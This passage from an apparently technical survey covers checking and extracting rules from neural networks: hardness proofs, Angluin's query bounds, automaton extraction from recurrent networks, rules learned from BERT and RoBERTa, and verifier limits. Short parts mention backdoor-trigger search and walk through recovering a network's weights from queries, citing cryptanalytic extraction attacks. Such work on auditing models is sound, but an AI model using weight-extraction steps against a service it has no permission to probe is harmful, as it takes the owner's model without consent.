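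Thrun used VIA to prove rules three decades before Wurm's paper, which overlooks this work and says that, as far as Wurm knew, nobody had tried to verify extracted rules. The general hardness of checking ReLU networks was also already known, and *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) credits it to Katz and colleagues and to Sälzer and Lange. Wurm's contribution is to work out what this hardness means for each kind of rule.

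### Other kinds of rule, and sets of rules

Restricting the form of the rules does not make the check easier in the worst case. Range conditions are a special case of oblique conditions, which are a special case of m-of-n conditions, and Wurm shows that the checks for all three are co-NP-complete. For an m-of-n rule, the evidence for an exception also lists which of the n tests the input meets.

The same holds for monotonicity rules, such as "raising x₁ never lowers the output". Monotonicity matters because a single label can prove an ordinary rule if the network is monotone. Wurm argues the point for networks of threshold units, using a network that computes a logical formula. If the network outputs 1 when every feature is true, the formula has a solution. If it outputs 0 there, a monotone network would have to output 0 everywhere, so the network is monotone exactly when the formula has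 no solution. Establishing monotonicity can therefore be as hard as the region checks it would replace, unless the signs of the weights already guarantee it.

Wurm also asks whether a set of rules, considered without a given network, is consistent and whether it is exhaustive. The set is consistent if some network obeys all of its rules, and exhaustive if the rules never allow more than one output for the same input. A set of monotonicity rules is always consistent and never exhaustive, because every constant network obeys it. For the other types of rule, Wurm proves that both questions are at least as hard as any problem in co-NP, and leaves open whether they are harder.

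These proofs allow a rule's condition to be a complicated formula. For plain "and" rules with yes-or-no features, consistency is easy to check. Two rules conflict only if they predict different classes and don't test any feature for opposite values, so checking 1,000 rules takes at most 499,500 quick comparisons. Exhaustiveness is still hard to check, because any 3SAT problem can be turned into such rules. Each clause becomes a rule that applies when the clause is false, so "x₁ or x₂ or x₃" becomes a rule with the condition "not x₁ and not x₂ and not x₃". The rules then cover every input exactly when the 3SAT problem has no solution.

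Wurm also proves that, for numerical outputs, if a consistent, finite set of range, oblique and m-of-n rules allows only one function, that function is constant. Any non-constant ReLU network has a small box in which the output changes steadily and each rule's condition holds either everywhere or nowhere. Wurm alters the network inside this box so that it gives outputs from the same range at slightly different inputs. The altered network still satisfies every rule, because a rule's conclusion limits the output without relating it to the input. For example, "if x is between 0 and 1, the output is between 0 and 1" allows both x and 1 − x.

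The theorem does not extend to class labels. Three rules for class 1, together with rules for class 0, determine all 32 labels of the one-unit network.

### Logistic units and the exponential function

A complete check of a ReLU network may be slow, but it always finishes. For networks with several layers of logistic units, nobody knows whether the problem is decidable, meaning that some method always finishes with the right answer.

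Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, connect rule checking for logistic networks to Tarski's question, from the 1950s, of whether some method can decide every statement about the real numbers that uses addition, multiplication, comparison and the exponential function. Such statements can describe a logistic unit, because y = σ(x) is equivalent to (eˣ + 1)y = eˣ. If such a method exists, rule checking for logistic networks is also decidable.

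Isac and colleagues also prove the converse, but only for networks that may combine ReLU, logistic and tanh units with a less common type, NLReLU, which computes ln(ReLU(x) + 1). For x between 0 and 1,

ln x = σ⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + ln(1 + x),

so questions about these networks can express logarithms. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, which supplies the multiplication that the network's own weighted sums lack. A complete verifier for such networks would therefore solve Tarski's problem. For networks with only logistic units, the converse remains unproved, so checking them might be decidable even if Tarski's problem is not. Isac and colleagues cite earlier work showing that it is decidable with one hidden layer.

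*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) still describes the status of Tarski's problem as unknown. The problem is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true. That conjecture limits how many algebraic relations can hold between numbers and their exponentials, and *Constant-Depth Rational-Weight GNNs and their Connection to Schanuel's Conjecture* (2026) presents it as unproved.

The obstacle is an exact tie between the lowest output and the threshold. Suppose a rule requires the output to stay above 0.5 throughout a box. Splitting the box finely enough will eventually prove the rule if the lowest output is 0.51, or find an exception if it is 0.49. If the lowest output is exactly 0.5, the bounds keep approaching the threshold and the search never ends.

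Allowing a small error removes this obstacle. According to Isac and colleagues, deciding whether an output can come within a tolerance ε of a threshold is NP-complete for both logistic and ReLU networks. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) reports the same for a version with a safety margin, covering tanh, logistic, GELU and Swish units. The result holds even for networks six units wide, so making a network narrow does not make the check easy.

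*Iterated Narrow Networks* shows that, without the margin, the search for an exception is ∃ℝ-hard for several other activation functions, including ELU, arctan and the Gaussian. The search is then at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in the real numbers.

The problem is no easier in theory on real computers, even though they store only finitely many digits and one could in principle try every input. Isac and colleagues cite a result that checking quantized networks, which calculate with low-precision numbers, against requirements about individual bits is PSPACE-hard. Researchers believe that PSPACE contains much harder problems than co-NP does.

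### Finding the shortest rule

The discussion so far has assumed that the rule is given. In *Rule Extraction*, Zhou (2004) highlights a result from Golea's 1996 paper *On the complexity of rule extraction from neural networks and network querying*, which is that extracting rules is NP-hard in many cases, whether from a trained network or directly from the data. Training a network first therefore does not generally avoid the difficulty.

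The difficulty depends on which rule one wants. The condition-dropping loop may miss the shortest rule for its seed. Suppose a network outputs 1 when each of the groups {x₁, x₂}, {x₁, x₃} and {x₁, x₄} contains at least one true feature. If the seed has all four features true and the loop drops x₁ first, it ends with "x₂ and x₃ and x₄", although "x₁" alone is enough.

For networks of this kind, the shortest rule for class 1 corresponds to the smallest set of features that includes at least one from every group. Finding that set is the hitting set problem, which is NP-hard. Finding the shortest rule can therefore be hard even when every region check is trivial. The checks are trivial here because the network is monotone, so a single label is enough to answer each subset query.

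*On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (2021) studies the related task of switching off as many of an input's true features as possible without changing its class. It proves that this task is NP-hard for random forests, boosted trees and multilayer networks with yes-or-no features. For a monotone network and class 1, the features left on form the shortest rule. For other networks, they may not form a valid rule, because switching some of the other features back on could change the class.

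Without monotonicity, the shortest rule is harder to find than a hitting set. The question becomes whether there is a condition with at most k tests such that every input that meets it gets class C. Problems of this form, "is there a choice that works in every case?", make up a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which researchers believe to be larger than both NP and co-NP. A short construction shows that the shortest-rule problem is as hard as any of them. Take a formula φ(x, y) and ask whether some setting of x₁ to xₙ makes it true for every setting of y:

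1. Give the network two features, pᵢ and qᵢ, for each xᵢ, and one feature for each variable in y.
2. Let the output be 1 if every pair has at least one true feature and, in addition, either some pair has both features true or φ holds. In φ, xᵢ counts as true if pᵢ is true and as false otherwise.
3. Look for a valid rule with at most n tests that covers the input in which all features are true.

Such a rule must include exactly one feature from each pair, because if it included neither, both could be false. The choice within each pair sets xᵢ to true or false, and the rule is valid exactly when φ then holds for every y.

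A perfect verifier would therefore not be enough to find shortest rules quickly, because we would still have to search through candidate conditions. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* similarly concludes that a fixed number of verification calls cannot replace the search through possible backdoor triggers, which are patterns that make a network misclassify a certain share of the inputs containing them.

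### Angluin's lower bounds on the number of queries

The hardness results above depend on assumptions such as P ≠ NP, but Angluin's lower bounds do not, because they apply only to the number of queries and not to the computation needed to choose or answer them.

The adversary that can force a learner to make 2ⁿ − 1 guesses at one unknown string of n bits also defeats several other types of query. The unknown set contains only that string, and the learner may submit only sets with one element. The adversary keeps a list of the strings that are still possible and, as long as there are at least two, answers as follows:

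| Query about the string s | Answer |
|---|---|
| Membership: is s in the set? | no |
| Equivalence: is {s} the set? | no, with s as the counterexample |
| Subset: is {s} part of the set? | no, with s as the counterexample |
| Disjointness: do {s} and the set have nothing in common? | yes |

Each answer rules out at most one string on the list, s, so the learner still needs 2ⁿ − 1 queries in the worst case, or 1,073,741,823 for n = 30. A single superset query, which asks whether {s} contains the whole unknown set, would identify the unknown string, because the only possible counterexample is that string itself.

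A single threshold unit can define the unknown set. With weights 1, −1 and 1 and a bias of −1.5, it outputs 1 only for the string 101. Anyone who can read the weights can find this string immediately, but finding it from labels alone may require trying almost every input.

Angluin shows that the bound stays at 2ⁿ − 1 even if the learner can submit any "and" condition, including those that cover larger regions, as long as the subset queries concern class 1. If only one input belongs to class 1, every region with two or more inputs contains an exception, so the answer for those regions is always no and the learner gains almost no information.

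Queries about class 0 are far more informative here. The rule "if x₁, then class 0" is valid exactly when x₁ is false in the one input of class 1. Asking this about each feature identifies that input with n queries, which for n = 30 means 30 queries instead of about a billion. Angluin calls these disjointness queries, and a network verifier can answer them as easily as any others. An extraction method that checks rules for both classes can therefore avoid an exponential number of queries that a method restricted to one class would have to make.

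There are also cases in which none of Angluin's six query types helps. The sixth type, exhaustiveness, asks whether a submitted set and the unknown set together contain everything. Participants in a seminar at the University of California, Santa Cruz, devised the example, called the double sunflower, in 1987. It has N = 2ⁿ possible sets, C₁ to C_N, over the elements x₁ to x_N, y₁ to y_N, z₁ and z₂. The set Cⱼ contains z₁, xⱼ and every y except yⱼ. The adversary answers every query about a set Cⱼ with no:

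| Query about Cⱼ | Counterexample | Possibility ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | xⱼ | Cⱼ |
| Subset | xⱼ | Cⱼ |
| Superset | yⱼ | Cⱼ |
| Disjointness | z₁ | none |
| Exhaustiveness | z₂ | none |

With membership queries, the learner still needs 2ⁿ − 1 queries. The adversary answers no for xⱼ and yes for yⱼ, and each answer rules out only Cⱼ. The answers for z₁ and z₂ are the same for every set, so they rule out none.

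This bound assumes that the learner may submit only the sets C₁ to C_N. If equivalence queries can be about any set, a majority vote described by Angluin needs at most log₂ N of them. The learner submits the set of all elements that belong to more than half of the remaining possibilities, so every counterexample rules out at least half of them. In the double sunflower with n ≥ 2, the majority set consists of z₁ and all the y's. It differs from the true set Cⱼ only in xⱼ and yⱼ, and either counterexample identifies j, so one query is enough.

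The language allowed for guesses also matters when learning short lists of rules. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can identify every list of at most k "and" rules, for any fixed k above 1, from equivalence queries alone if its guesses must also be such lists. A polynomial-time method does exist if it can also use membership queries or make guesses in a richer language.

A richer language reduces the number of queries needed but makes each one harder to answer. For a trained network, random examples replace equivalence queries, and they would almost never include the single string in the first example.

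### Worst cases and trained networks

Co-NP-completeness is a worst-case result over all networks, including those built to encode puzzles, so it does not show that a particular trained network is hard to check. Verifiers now settle most of the queries in their annual competition. Isac and colleagues also note that checking takes only polynomial time for some restricted classes of ReLU networks and requirements.

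The number of inputs is one reason why many real checks are manageable. In a network with one hidden layer of m ReLUs and d numeric inputs, each unit switches on or off along a flat boundary, and m such boundaries divide the input space into at most

C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,d)

pieces. With 50 units and five inputs, this gives at most 2,369,936 pieces, although there are about 10¹⁵ on/off patterns. Linear programming can check the pieces one by one. With 30 inputs, the limit rises to about 94% of all patterns, and listing the pieces is no longer practical. A narrow region also helps, because most units then stay on or stay off throughout.

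However, training may not avoid the hard cases. The theory describes how the work can grow with network size, so success on today's benchmarks is weak evidence that checks will succeed on networks with many more unstable units.

Angluin's bounds also apply only to exact identification. For the unknown string, she shows that a number of random examples proportional to n is enough to find, with high confidence, a set that rarely disagrees with the true one. If the string is rare, the learner can meet this standard by naming the wrong string. Similarly, if a network behaves normally except on one secret combination of 100 yes-or-no features, rules learned from labels could agree with it on every test input and still miss that combination. A region check over all the inputs would have to find it, which in the worst case is as hard as solving a 3SAT problem with 100 variables.

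## Checking a whole rule set against the network

A list of rules can be valid throughout and still describe little of a network. The first ten rules that Thrun extracted for the robot arm had no exceptions, but together they covered only 30.2% of the joint positions. A list of rules matches the network exactly on class C if two inclusions hold:

- Every input that the rules cover gets class C, so the list has no exceptions.
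- The rules cover every input that gets class C, so the list has no gaps.

A subset query checks a single rule for exceptions. Angluin defined the superset query to find gaps. It returns an input of class C that no rule covers, if there is one. The counterexample from an equivalence query can be either an exception or a gap.

The one-unit network from the first section has three maximally general rules for class 1. These lists each contain two or three rules:

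| Rules for class 1 | Exceptions | Gaps | A counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| "x₁, x₂, not x₅" and "x₁, x₂, x₃" | 0 | 2 | only x₁ and x₃ true |
| "x₁, x₂" and "x₁, x₃, not x₅" | 2 | 0 | only x₁, x₂ and x₅ true |
| all three maximally general rules | 0 | 0 | none |

Both faulty lists are wrong on two inputs, but they need opposite repairs. A gap is a seed for a new rule, while an exception means some rule has to become narrower. *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction between descriptions that are too restrictive and those that generalize too far.

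A verifier can look for inputs the rules miss by checking one more rule: "if no rule in the list covers the input, the network outputs another class". A rule doesn't cover an input that fails any one of its tests, so 20 rules with three tests each leave up to 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, combinations of failed tests. Many of these combinations are contradictory, and a good solver doesn't list them all, but this check can still be much harder than checking any single rule.

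Valid rules for every class match the network exactly if together they cover every input. Checking for gaps in that coverage no longer involves the network, although the previous section showed that it can still be as hard as 3SAT.

### Random samples instead of an equivalence query

*Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) notes that many practical systems can answer membership queries but can almost never feasibly answer equivalence queries. Angluin's substitute for an equivalence query is to compare the network and the description on randomly sampled inputs. The first input on which they disagree serves as the counterexample, and if they agree on the whole sample, the learner takes the answer to be yes.

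As before, the queries share the allowed risk δ, with δ/2^i for the i-th query, and a description with an error rate of ε or more passes q samples with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^q. This is no more than e^(−εq), and setting that equal to δ/2^i gives Angluin's schedule:

qᵢ = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2).

With ε and δ both at 0.05, the first query takes 74 samples, the tenth 199 and the hundredth 1,447. Each query needs about 14 more samples than the one before, and the first ten together need at most 1,366.

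This turns a method that learns exactly from equivalence queries into one that is probably approximately correct (PAC): with probability at least 1 − δ, its description is wrong on at most a fraction ε of inputs. Ozaki (2021), in *On the Complexity of Learning Description Logic Ontologies*, states the general result, which also holds when the learner can make membership queries. According to *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), most PAC algorithms that use membership queries come from exact learning in this way. The algorithm for monotone formulas described earlier is one of them. The reverse doesn't hold, because Ozaki cites specially constructed problems that a learner can solve approximately in polynomial time from random samples alone, but not exactly, even with membership and equivalence queries.

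A sampled equivalence query can easily miss gaps in the rules for a rare class. Suppose the network assigns class C to 1% of inputs. An empty list of rules then passes the first query, which uses 74 samples, 48% of the time. This doesn't violate the guarantee, because the empty list is wrong on only 1% of inputs. Measuring the share of class C that the rules miss requires inputs of class C. Ruling out a share of 5% or more takes 59 such inputs, and about 5,900 random inputs are needed to find them.

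### Learning an automaton from a recurrent network

Recurrent networks read a sequence one symbol at a time and update an internal vector, the state vector, after each symbol. Sequences can have any length, so rules have no fixed list of features to test. A common alternative is to describe the network with a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that moves from state to state as it reads and accepts or rejects the sequence according to its final state.

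Angluin's algorithm L\* (the name has nothing to do with the set L\* in the first section) learns such an automaton from membership and equivalence queries. It puts two beginnings of a word in the same state until it finds a continuation after which their labels differ. Suppose a network accepts words of 0s and 1s in which the number of 1s is divisible by three:

1. L\* asks for the labels of the empty word, "0" and "1". The answers are yes, yes and no, so "1" needs a state of its own.
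2. The labels for "10" and "11" are both no, so these words seem to belong with "1". The first automaton has two states and accepts only words without a 1.
3. An equivalence query returns the counterexample "111", which the network accepts.
4. In this word L\* finds the continuation "1", which separates "1" from "11": the network rejects "11" but accepts "111". "11" therefore gets a third state, and the new automaton is correct.

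In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) use a trained recurrent network as the oracle for L\*. To answer a membership query, they run the network on the word. To answer an equivalence query, they build a second, rougher automaton from the network by dividing its state vectors into groups and treating each group as one state. They then walk through this automaton and the one L\* proposes in parallel, looking for two kinds of conflict.

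If the network's label for a word differs from the L\* automaton's, the word is a counterexample. The other conflict arises when two words lead to the same group of state vectors but to different states of the L\* automaton. L\* proposes the smallest automaton for its behaviour, so some continuation leads from those two states to different labels. Weiss and colleagues add this continuation to both words and label the extended words with the network. If either label differs from the L\* automaton's, that extended word is a counterexample. Otherwise, the group mixes vectors that behave differently, and the method splits it.

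Every counterexample is therefore real. But even when the two automata agree, both may differ from the network in the same way, and Weiss and colleagues point out that agreement does not prove equivalence. Validity interval analysis has the opposite weakness. It can prove that a rule is correct, but a rule it fails to confirm may still be correct.

The method starts with a single group, so it could accept a tiny, wrong automaton almost at once. To prevent this, Weiss and colleagues supply one accepted and one rejected word in advance and make the first split produce as many as 1,024 groups. They extracted the correct automaton in under two seconds for each of seven small benchmark languages. They also trained 54 networks on random automata, and for 36 of them the extraction ended with exactly the language the network had been trained on. In one case the method accepted a two-state automaton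 that matched the network poorly.

They compared the method with random sampling on balanced parentheses, a language of words made from 26 letters and two brackets in which every opening bracket has a matching closing one. Each extraction had 400 seconds. Accuracy here means agreement with the network on its training words:

| Network type | Accuracy, two automata | Accuracy, random sampling | Nesting depth, two automata | Nesting depth, random sampling |
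|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 99.98% | 87.12% | 8 | 2 |
| LSTM | 99.98% | 94.19% | 8 | 3 |

L\* learned one more level of nesting from nearly every counterexample. For the GRU network, comparing automata produced ten counterexamples in about 50 seconds, while sampling produced two. Random words rarely contain deep nesting. The chance that a random six-symbol word is "((()))" is one in 482 million. An automaton that handles only two levels is therefore almost perfect on random words and would satisfy a PAC guarantee for them. It does much worse on the training words, which nest up to 11 deep.

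One of the ten counterexamples was a word with unbalanced brackets that the network accepted, although it had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training words correctly. Similarly, a network trained to recognise simple email addresses had made no mistakes on 40,000 training words and 2,000 test words, but within seconds the method found that it accepted "25.net". Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. The search for counterexamples was useful because it exposed errors that the test set had missed, but it did not lead to a usable automaton. The last automaton extracted had 134 states, and its accuracy on the training words was close to chance. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what the network had learned.

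### Exact answers for binarized networks

An exact equivalence query is possible when the network can be written as a logical formula. This is true of a binarized network with yes-or-no inputs, because every unit has only two possible outputs. A SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, can then look for an input on which the network and a proposed rule set differ. It either finds such an input or proves that none exists.

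An Angluin-style learner can turn a small binarized network into an ordered binary decision diagram, using a SAT solver as its oracle. The diagram is a decision tree that tests the features in the same order on every path and merges identical subtrees. Ideas from L\* apply because the diagram resembles an automaton that reads the features one after another.

Merging can greatly shorten a description. The 15-of-30 unit described earlier has more than 155 million maximally general rules. A decision diagram for the same unit needs at most one internal node for each combination of true and false counts that leaves the outcome open. The outcome is open while at most 14 features are true and at most 15 are false, so 15 × 16 = 240 internal nodes are enough.

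Such a diagram also gives exact counts instead of estimates. Adding the counts from the two branches at each node, from the bottom up, gives the number of inputs in each class. For the 15-of-30 unit, 614,429,672 of the 1,073,741,824 inputs are in class 1. The same kind of calculation gives a rule's exact exception rate.

Network size is the obstacle to checking a whole rule set. *BDD4BNN* (2021) describes the learning approach as limited to relatively small regions and toy networks, such as one with 64 inputs, five hidden units and two outputs. In *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (2020), Shi, Shih and colleagues compile binary neural networks more efficiently by starting from an algorithm that converts a single unit. In their case study on handwritten digits, two networks trained on the same data were both very accurate but differed widely in how easily small changes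 to an image changed the answer.

### Horn rules from language models

Blum, Koudijs and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Language Models*, applied sampled equivalence queries to the base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa, four language models that fill in a blank in a sentence. The sentences had the form "___ was born after 1970 in Africa and is a dancer", and the question was whether the model gave "He" or "She" the higher probability.

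The rules are Horn rules, which take the form "if these features are all true, then this one is too" or "these features never occur together". Blum and colleagues treat gender as a feature alongside the period, place and occupation, for a total of 26 yes-or-no features. A membership query presents a combination that includes a gender, and the answer is yes if the model chooses the matching pronoun. The rule "nurse and male never occur together" therefore means the model chooses "She" for every nurse.

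Angluin, Frazier and Pitt introduced the original algorithm in 1992. It starts without rules, so it allows every combination. Suppose it receives the counterexample "nurse, male, Europe, after 1970", which the model rejects. It adds rules whose condition is this whole combination. If a later counterexample is "nurse, male, Asia, before 1875", it takes the features that the two share and makes a membership query about "nurse, male" alone. The model rejects this too, so the condition shrinks to these two features. When the model accepts a counterexample, the algorithm removes any rules that the counterexample violates. For a target with m rules over n features, the algorithm needs on the order of mn equivalence queries and m²n membership queries.

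These bounds assume that Horn rules can describe the network exactly. That requires a special property: if the network accepts two combinations, it must also accept the one made up of the features they share. Blum and colleagues give an example with four features in which the network accepts a combination exactly when a is false and b or c is true. It accepts {b, d} and {c, d} but rejects {d}, so no set of Horn rules fits. The original algorithm can then run forever:

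1. It receives {d} as a counterexample and adds the rules "if d, then a", "if d, then b", "if d, then c" and "d never occurs".
2. The accepted combination {b, d} removes all of these except "if d, then b".
3. The accepted combination {c, d} removes that rule too. The list is empty again, and the next counterexample can be {d}.

Their modified algorithm stores the accepted combinations. Once it has stored {b, d} and {c, d}, it determines that no Horn rule can exclude {d} without also excluding one of them. It then adds "if d, then a or b or c", which excludes only {d}, and continues. When it finishes, its Horn rules are exactly those that follow from the network's behaviour, a set called the Horn envelope. In the example, the envelope contains only the rule "a never occurs". The algorithm always stops, but it may take exponential time if there are many combinations like {d}. Blum and colleagues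 prove that finding the envelope in polynomial time is as hard as learning arbitrary logical formulas from the same queries.

Each run in the experiments stopped after 50, 100 or 200 sampled equivalence queries, with ten runs at each limit. With 200 queries, five rules appeared in every run for all four models. Under these rules, the models chose "She" for nurses and "He" for priests, mathematicians, footballers and bankers. Some rules were specific to one model. In all ten runs with BERT-large, the algorithm found "if lawyer and female, then Australia", meaning the model chose "She" for a lawyer only when the sentence placed the birth in Australia.

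A run with 200 queries took between 12 and 16 hours on average, although the template allows only 660 sentences (six periods, ten places and eleven occupations, including "unknown" values). A rule about one occupation covers 60 of them, so 60 membership queries would prove or refute it. Labelling all 660 would answer every equivalence query exactly. The algorithm is useful only for templates with far more combinations.

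The limit on queries also removed the statistical guarantee, because a run that reaches its limit stops without testing its final list of rules on a fresh sample. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, a 2024 paper by Ozaki and three colleagues, points out that running the algorithm without the limit could have provided a PAC guarantee.

### Decision trees with a guarantee

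That paper takes a different route to a guarantee on the same four models. Its algorithm, TREPAC, draws one sample at the start, labels it with membership queries and fits a decision tree. Trepan, by contrast, draws new inputs at every node. The required sample size depends on how many trees the algorithm could have produced. If there are H possible trees, the probability that any tree with an error rate above ε fits all m labels is at most H·e^(−εm), so

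m ≥ (1/ε) ln(H/δ)

labels are enough for a tree that fits them all. The paper extends this bound to trees that misclassify up to k of the labelled inputs. With ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, it calculates these sample sizes:

| Internal nodes | No mistakes | Up to 5 | Up to 10 | Up to 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 124 | 204 | 277 | 349 |
| 6 | 201 | 280 | 353 | 425 |
| 10 | 257 | 336 | 409 | 481 |
| 18 | 321 | 401 | 474 | 546 |

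(The figures in the "no mistakes" column are slightly too low. The proof multiplies the bound by an extra ε that doesn't apply when there are no mistakes, and without it the first entry is 133. The paper also counts n²² trees with n internal nodes over its 22 features. For 18 nodes that is about 4 × 10²⁷, whereas combining every tree shape with every choice of features gives about 7 × 10³², although many of those trees are equivalent.)

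Trees with 18 internal nodes fitted every label for all four models. The most frequent rule was again that nurses are female, followed by rules that industrialists, footballers and boxers are male. The RoBERTa trees made more errors than the BERT trees of the same size, which suggests that the RoBERTa models follow more complicated patterns.

As with the Horn rules, the set of inputs is small enough to label completely. The template's five periods, nine places and eight occupations give only 360 sentences, and a sample of 546 draws covers about 281 of them on average. The models took between 85 and 510 seconds to label the samples. Labelling all 360 sentences once would have taken about as long and given the exact fidelity of every tree, instead of a guarantee that the error rate is probably below 20%.

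The bound is much more useful for larger templates because it doesn't depend directly on the number of inputs. With 60 independent yes-or-no features there are about 10¹⁸ inputs, but the same way of counting trees gives a bound of only 342 labels for a tree with three internal nodes. The theorem assumes that some tree of the chosen size matches the model exactly, though, and a tree this small may not fit the labels. The sample size is valid without this assumption, but the algorithm may then find no tree that makes few enough mistakes for the guarantee to apply.

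### What the PAC guarantee leaves open

A PAC guarantee limits the error rate of a whole description, so it may provide little information about an individual rule. In the TREPAC experiments, an error rate of 20% allows 72 wrong answers among the 360 sentences. Each occupation appears in only 45 sentences, so a tree could be wrong on every sentence about nurses and still satisfy the guarantee. The labels are better evidence here, since 124 random draws include about 15 sentences about nurses, and a tree that fits all the draws must get those right. To limit the exception rate of one rule, one has to sample from that rule's region.

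As with the sampling tests for single rules, the guarantee depends on the distribution the sample came from. For example, if two features are always equal in the data, a rule can test the wrong one and still agree with the network on every sampled input.

In *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, Gourdeau (2023) studied what a learner needs to produce a description that agrees with its target on all inputs close to the data. If nothing is known about the distribution, no learner can guarantee this for any non-trivial class of functions, even if only one yes-or-no feature may change. If up to ρ features may change, the number of samples needed to learn an "and" rule without negations can grow at least as fast as 2^ρ, even when the inputs are uniformly random. Membership queries about inputs near the sample do not remove this exponential growth.

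A local equivalence query checks whether the description and the target agree everywhere within a certain distance of a sampled input, and returns a counterexample if they do not. Gourdeau shows that these queries make robust learning possible for any distribution if that distance is at least as large as the input changes that matter. With a smaller distance, robust learning remains impossible for many classes of functions.

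Local equivalence queries on a trained network are the kind of region check that verifiers already perform. One subset query is enough if the extracted rules assign the same class to the whole neighbourhood of an input, but if a boundary between rules runs through the neighbourhood, each part needs its own query.

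## Which models each kind of query can be used on

Membership queries work on almost any classifier, because they only require submitting an input and reading the class. According to Craven, Trepan requires each input to be a list of feature values and the output to be a class or something the user can turn into one. Trepan can also describe one part of a network, such as a group of hidden units. If the class is whether those units are highly active, the tree shows which inputs activate them. This requires access to the units' activations.

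Methods that check a region, such as validity interval analysis (VIA) and network verifiers, need the network's weights to calculate with, so they don't work on a model that a company offers only as an online service.

The network also has to fit in memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, explain that standard verification software keeps the weights and the coefficients of its linear bounds on a single graphics processor. They tested a network with 4,096 inputs and one hidden layer of 262,144 units, whose weights take about 4 GB. Bounding its output for a batch of 2,048 inputs took about 27 GB. Splitting the work between two processors halved the memory each needed, but in deeper networks it made the bounds much looser.

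### Recovering the weights from queries

Membership queries can sometimes reveal the weights, which would make region checks possible on a model that outsiders can only query. The output of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces, and each hidden unit creates a crease where it switches on. Take the unit from an earlier section that outputs 1 only for the string 101, and replace its threshold function with a ReLU:

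output = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1.5)

Someone who doesn't know the weights can find them as follows:

1. Keep x₂ and x₃ at 0 and raise x₁. The output stays at 0 until x₁ reaches 1.5 and then rises. Repeated halving locates this crease.
2. Query a point beyond the crease, such as (2, 0, 0). The output is 0.5.
3. Raise each feature by 0.1 in turn. The outputs are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.6, so the slopes are 1, −1 and 1. These are the weights.
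4. Subtract the weighted inputs from the output at (2, 0, 0). The bias is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5.

With n features, steps 2 and 3 take n + 1 queries. Angluin's lower bound of 2ⁿ − 1 queries doesn't apply, because this method submits values such as 2 for a yes-or-no feature and reads the output as a precise number. The method wouldn't work on a service that accepts only 0 and 1 or returns only a class.

With more hidden units, the difficulty is to work out which crease belongs to which unit. Daniely and Granot (2021), in *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network*, proved that a polynomial number of queries is enough to reconstruct networks with one or two hidden layers of ReLUs exactly. For two hidden layers, which they count as three layers, the proof needs precise numerical outputs and three assumptions:

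- The weights contain no unlucky coincidences, such as a crease parallel to one of the axes. A weight of exactly 0 causes this, but a tiny random change to the weights removes it.
- The first hidden layer has no more units than there are inputs.
- A change in any first-layer activation always changes the output. This is true of most networks whose second hidden layer is at least 3.5 times as wide as the first.

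Ordinary networks can easily fall outside these limits. The medical network from the first section has 30 inputs and hidden layers of 32 and 16 units. Its first hidden layer is slightly too wide for the proof, and its second is far too narrow for the last assumption to be likely.

Later attacks handle deeper networks. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) demonstrates a key step, finding the signs of the units, on an image classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 units. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) presents an attack that needs only class labels. Its proof of concept recovered about a million parameters of an image classifier, but a complete attack on a model behind a service remains future work.

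An approximate copy is less useful for proving rules. *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (Chen, Klivans and Meka, 2021) gives an algorithm that approximates any ReLU network with one hidden layer, with a small average error on Gaussian inputs. As with Maire's approximated networks, a rule that holds for the copy may have an exception in the original. If the two outputs differ by at most η throughout the region, the verifier can require the copy's output to clear the decision threshold by more than η, and the proof then also holds for the original.

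### Which architectures a region check can handle

VIA needs continuous, monotonic transfer functions because it inverts them. GELU, the transfer function in the language model GPT-2, isn't monotonic. It dips below 0 before it rises, so two different sums can give the same activation. VIA's linear programs are also limited to weighted sums, while transformers, the architecture behind current language models, multiply activations by each other.

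Verifiers are more flexible, but someone has to work out bounds for every type of layer. According to Ladner and colleagues, the competition winner α,β-CROWN supports convolutional, pooling and recurrent layers, residual connections and transformers. Its supported functions include ReLU, tanh, logistic and trigonometric functions. A membership query needs no such bounds, even for a new architecture.

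Long inputs are another obstacle. Verifiers for networks that read sequences usually treat each step as a further layer, so the work grows with the length of the text. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, avoid this for some state-space models, a family that includes Mamba and stores what it has read in a state of fixed size. Suppose one number in this state follows the rule

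h ← 0.9h + u, with u between −0.1 and 0.1.

If h starts between −1 and 1, it stays there, because 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 = 1. One calculation therefore covers texts of every length.

In Mamba, the factor 0.9 depends on the text, which makes the bounds looser. Xie and Alanwar's bounds can cover any number of repetitions of a passage, or every text made from a given set of tokens (words or pieces of words). In their tests, the bounds for token sets were informative mainly when the set contained a single token. For GRU and LSTM networks, the ranges stopped being useful after a few dozen tokens.

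### How far region checks reach transformers

The multiplications in a transformer are part of attention, which determines how much each token draws on the others. They are hard to bound tightly. For example, if q and k both lie between 0 and 1, their product is at most q and at most k. When q = 1 and k = 0, the product is 0, but the bound based on q allows 1.

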